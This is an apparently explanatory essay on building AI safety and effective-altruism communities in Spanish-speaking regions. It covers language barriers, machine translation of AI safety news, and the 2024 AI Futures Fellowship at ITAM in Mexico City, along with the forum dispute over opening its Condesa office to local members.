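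The nearest evidence comes from philosophy. Uwe Peters and colleagues surveyed 1,615 philosophers in 68 countries, and Utrecht University's *Non-native English speakers face significant disadvantages in the humanities* summarises the results. Non-native speakers, even proficient ones, took considerably longer to read and to prepare talks in English. They also had more English manuscripts rejected and felt more anxious about speaking up in workshops. People in AI safety probably face some of the same difficulties. But the survey covers only people who became philosophers despite these difficulties, so it cannot show how many others gave up.

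Language also may not be the main bottleneck. Osmani reports hearing from directors of regional groups that good people drift away because the field offers them no clear path or credentials. The 2026 survey of Latin America found capable people but no permanent university laboratory for technical AI safety. A commenter on the survey who had looked at early careers in Chile wrote that most of the best opportunities were in the US, China, the UK or the EU. If so, a course in Spanish can bring in people who would never have started in English, but many of them will need English soon after.

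### Does machine translation weaken the case?

AI has made it very cheap to produce Spanish versions of English material. *AI safety briefing in PT and ES* describes Horizonte IA, a daily digest of AI safety news that follows more than 50 sources in English, Portuguese and Spanish and uses Claude or ChatGPT to select, summarise and translate the stories. Tlön uses AI voices for most of its audio because it concluded that human narrators were not worth the extra cost and trouble.

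This removes much of the need to translate standard texts by hand and makes it easier to avoid forming two isolated communities. In 2023, Agustín's bilingual posts would have meant doing a lot of the work twice. Now a nervous writer can draft in Spanish and publish in both languages the same day, though this only reduces isolation if people in places like Oxford want to read the result.

A good translation does not seem to attract readers by itself. In *New Spanish-language book on "classical EA"*, Melchor (2025) noted that the Spanish editions of two well-known EA books, *The Scout Mindset* and *What We Owe the Future*, had nine and six Amazon reviews worldwide. His publisher argued that a Spanish author with a local following would sell far better than a little-known foreign one, which helped persuade him to write his own book on effective giving. Amazon reviews are a crude measure, and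 Melchor had a book to promote. He acknowledged that Spaniards read international bestsellers such as *Sapiens* overwhelmingly in translation, so fame probably matters more than the original language.

Nobody seems to have tested whether Spanish-speaking readers respond better to original articles than to machine translations of equally good English ones. For now, the case for original writing rests on local examples, an author whom readers already trust, and practice for people who want to join the debate, none of which translation software can supply. Ruiz-Martínez's academic colleagues could already read about EA in translation, but they wanted to know what it had to do with Colombia.

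## What did the AI fellowship in Mexico City do, and why was it disputed?

Aristizábal's biggest project on record, the AI Futures Fellowship, recruited worldwide rather than from the Spanish-speaking network. She and Jaime Andrés Fernández ran it at ITAM in January and February 2024 for early-career people who wanted to understand and reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They expected most applicants to be between the end of an undergraduate degree and a postdoc, and did not require a background in machine learning.

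Each fellow was to agree on a project with a mentor at the start and work on it for eight weeks, with weekly seminars and question sessions with experts. AmAristizabal and Fernandez expected most fellows to write a research report on a specific problem. Others could learn and summarise a subject, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model) or the governance of computing power.

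Mentors gave about an hour a week, in person or remotely, and received $1,000. A total of about eight hours is enough to help someone choose a sensible question and to comment on a draft, but hardly enough to work through the research together. Fellows would have had to learn a good deal from one another and from whoever else was around.

That made the office important. It was in Condesa, a green district full of cafés and popular with foreigners, and the organisers offered spare desks to visiting AI researchers. Aristizábal published a separate invitation to these visitors on 28 July 2023, the same day as the call for fellows, according to *Coworking spaces*, an index of posts on the EA Forum.

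Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $390,155 to Aristizábal for what it called "a global research program" on catastrophic risks from AI. Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates the award to August 2023. The grant was almost twice what the Observatory later got for two years of AI Risk Explorer. The fellows' room had space for about 17 people, or roughly $23,000 per place. The number of fellows is not public, and visitors came and went, so the cost per person may have been well below that.

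Only one fellow's name is public. Michelle Malonza, a law graduate, became a research associate at the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi, according to *Michelle Malonza*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). She was also due to spend time at CSER on a project about how democracies can responsibly bring AI into their critical infrastructure. The organisers hoped to support careers like hers, but there is no way to tell how much the fellowship contributed to it, and her fellowship project is not on record.

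Aristizábal wrote that fellows and visitors had given "overwhelmingly positive feedback", but she published no survey. There is also no public list of projects, no evaluation and no sign of a second edition, so the results cannot be judged. Even a list of the fellows and what each was doing a year later would have helped a lot.

### The argument over the office

On 14 February 2024, while the fellowship was still running, AmAristizabal and Fernandez (2024) asked in *Coworking space in Mexico City* whether other people or organisations would like to use the office. They wanted to keep it for future editions and considered opening it to outside teams and individuals, especially when the fellowship did not need it. They were unsure about funding and called the idea exploratory.

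Sandra Malagón, who coordinated the Spanish-speaking network, objected. On 20 February she asked in a separate forum post whether coworking spaces in poorer countries should open with or without local members. The next day she commented on the office post that several local members had concerns about the place, including its cost and how it looked to outsiders. She said that she and others had heard in November that it had no room for them, and asked whether that had changed. She feared that what could become the main EA-aligned workspace in Mexico would not suit the people already working there, though she acknowledged that she might be heavily biased.

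In a second comment that day, she wrote that Condesa, and this space in particular, had problems with including local people. She said locals wanted to work alongside international visitors somewhere they would feel welcome, and that the city had other places that were "maybe not as beautiful but excellent". At the public prices, her organisation would have had to spend at least twice as much on space, and she thought the address might harm its work with UNAM, the national university.

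Aristizábal replied on 22 February, in her latest public statement on record. She said the office was part of a university programme devoted only to AI, not an EA space or an attempt to build an EA community in Mexico, though she would be happy to see others build one. Many fellows and visitors, she added, had no connection with EA. She and Fernández were Colombian, but most of the ITAM colleagues who had worked closely with them were Mexican, and she wanted people to acknowledge their work.

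She argued that the space was cheaper in practice than many alternatives, because elsewhere the programme would have had to hire someone to arrange catering, talks and furniture. She said the arrangement had also let the programme accept visitors from low- and middle-income countries and subsidise places for people who could not otherwise have come. She knew of no incidents of discrimination during the fellowship or in the building generally, and she had found the mostly Mexican staff kind. She asked anyone who knew of an incident to report it to the organisers or to EA's Community Health team, which handles complaints. She also pointed out that Malagón had never visited the office.

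Malagón replied in *Coworking space in Mexico City* that she had never questioned using the office for the fellowship, and was glad the organisers had found the best place for it. She objected only to offering it to everyone else. An invitation on the EA Forum would attract the people and organisations working on these subjects, so she thought it naive to expect that the office wouldn't become their main space in Mexico. If it was only for the fellowship, she said, the organisers should say so.

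Much of Aristizábal's reply therefore defended a choice that Malagón accepted. The remaining disagreement was about how people would use the office once the fellowship shared it, which the organisers' intentions could not settle. Michelle Bruno, a member of the local community, wrote on 25 February that people who had attended the programme were already calling it the country's EA hub. Still, a room for 17 people would not have prevented anyone who could pay for another one from opening it.

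Money was a sore point because, according to Malagón and Bruno, Mexican members had proposed their own coworking space the year before, and Aristizábal had reviewed the plan and advised against it. Bruno added that the project was then turned down. She asked what had changed, and what analysis now made a shared office worthwhile. Neither Aristizábal nor Fernández posted again in the thread, so it doesn't include their account of the earlier decision. There may have been good reasons to reject one plan and explore the other, since the fellowship already had an office and a grant. At some point the organisers closed their form, explaining only that their plans were "changing quickly".

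### Cost, comfort and feedback

Bruno thought the space was expensive even for Condesa and asked the organisers to publish a comparison with the alternatives, but they didn't. The two claims about cost can both be true. A programme that feeds and hosts a group of foreigners for two months saves a lot by renting somewhere with a restaurant and event staff, while a small Mexican organisation that mainly needs desks would pay for services it could do without.

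Discrimination is harder to assess. Bruno referred to public Google reviews that accused the place of classism and of treating Mexicans badly. She had visited it when local members were looking for an office, and said that people who had been there during the fellowship, some of them foreigners, had volunteered similar comments. Online reviews and second-hand remarks are not strong evidence of how the staff generally behaved. But the good feedback Aristizábal cited came from fellows and visitors, and people who expected to feel unwelcome would mostly have stayed away, so it could not show whether Mexicans outside the programme would have felt comfortable there.

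Aristizábal also wrote that she was surprised, because the organisers had received no similar feedback. Bruno answered that locals had raised the same concerns at an earlier residency in Mexico, while planning their own hub, and again while planning the regional EA conference. The two accounts do not conflict if Aristizábal meant only feedback on this fellowship and its office, but Bruno complained that the earlier conversations should have counted.

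They also disagreed about Condesa. Aristizábal described it as "more gentrified and international", which in her experience had some benefits for a global programme, such as making it comfortable for visitors from other LMICs who spoke no Spanish to get around. Another commenter described an enormous local backlash against remote workers, and said restaurants were printing menus in English and using less chilli. Bruno was surprised to see anyone list benefits of gentrification, and thought the proposal would worsen the city's inequality and housing problems. One office of this size probably had very little effect on rents, but how a project looks to its neighbours matters if it hopes to recruit them.

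Bruno wrote in Spanish and asked for the post in both languages, because an English text would reach mostly international readers. A year earlier, Aristizábal had warned about two isolated communities with unequal power. The forum's index later showed the office post with 55 points and Malagón's question with minus one. The votes reflect what the forum's readers liked, and most of those readers did not live in Mexico City.

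### A global programme or a regional community?

Nearly everyone in this argument was Latin American, but Bruno considered the fellowship international even though two Colombians ran it. She reported a feeling among Mexican members that international groups' proposals got priority over local ones, as if locals could not lead. She also said that ITAM students she had asked did not know the programme existed, and she wanted to know whether Mexico was anything more than a venue.

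Malagón had faced a similar complaint about the earlier residency that Bruno mentioned. It brought around a hundred people to live and work in Mexico City between November 2022 and January 2023. They stayed about four weeks on average, and the residency cost about $333,000 in total. In the comments on *Reflecting on the EA Mexico Residency Fellowship*, a participant objected that the housing and the office were both in one of the most upscale districts. Most participants were not Mexican, and many had little contact with Mexican members, although the participant recalled that the organisers had advertised the residency as a way to help those members.

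Malagon replied that the programme was "never solely focused on the Mexican community" and that it had achieved its purpose of connecting Latin Americans with people elsewhere. The organisers had cancelled their community events in the city because of the scandal around FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had sponsored the residency. The cancellations make the residency a poor test of whether such a programme can bring visitors and locals together. Still, if the two groups could miss each other at a programme meant to connect the region with the wider movement, a programme without that aim could hardly rely on them meeting by chance.

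The same participant calculated that the money could have paid for eight full-time organisers in Latin America for a year, at $40,000 each. Malagón thought the comparison unfair because funding had been available for both at the time. Her objection would be weaker for the ITAM grant, which came after FTX's money had gone and would have covered nine organisers at that rate. But nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy would have funded organisers instead. It had classified the grant as support for growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, wherever they live.

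Aristizábal's stated aim was also global. She wrote that much of the organisers' work went into "diversifying the pool of people working on important problems within AI". She had explained why diversity mattered to her in *Geographic diversity in EA*, a comment written during the pandemic. She suspected that EA was neglecting some relevant questions because its members came from too few places. She asked whether donors in countries with weak currencies could do more good by giving locally, whether policy careers are more valuable where institutions are weaker, and whether EA could appeal to people whose altruism comes from religion, family or national feeling. She had no strong position on most of these questions, and asked readers to tell her if someone had already answered them.

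An international fellowship can serve that aim without having a lasting effect in Mexico. A lawyer from Nairobi may notice a problem that a programmer in California would miss, and it makes little difference where they meet. But some of Aristizábal's own questions require people who stay in one place. Someone who wants to improve policy in Mexico needs contacts in Mexican institutions that take years to build, and two months with visiting researchers is at best a start.

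A programme that goes well can also serve one aim and set back the other. Suppose a Mexican fellow gets a research job in London. The pool of people working on AI becomes more diverse, but Mexico loses someone who might have taught a course or advised a ministry. The loss need not be permanent, since she may come back with better contacts or help others follow her. To know whether a community was growing, one would have to count the people still active in the region a few years later, rather than the fellows who found work in AI safety.

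Restricting admission to Latin Americans would only partly help. *LATAM Research Fellowship*, an early-stage proposal, described a twelve-week programme much like the one at ITAM, with an hour of mentoring a week. The plan was to admit only Latin Americans and to look beyond traditional credentials. This would have guaranteed that the benefits went to people from the region, but graduates could still have left the region, and the programme would have done nothing for fellows from Africa or Asia, whom Aristizábal also wanted to reach.

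The commenters in Mexico made the most constructive suggestions. Alonso Flores, who had not visited the office either, accepted on 26 February that sharing it made sense for the fellowship and that the organisers were not trying to build a local community. But he thought their decisions could help or hinder later projects in Mexico, and he asked them to find out what Mexican members needed before looking for organisations to fill the desks. Bruno suggested sending the post to Mexican groups and adding a question to the form about whether people thought the place was suitable. The organisers could have done all of this in a week or two without changing whom they admitted.
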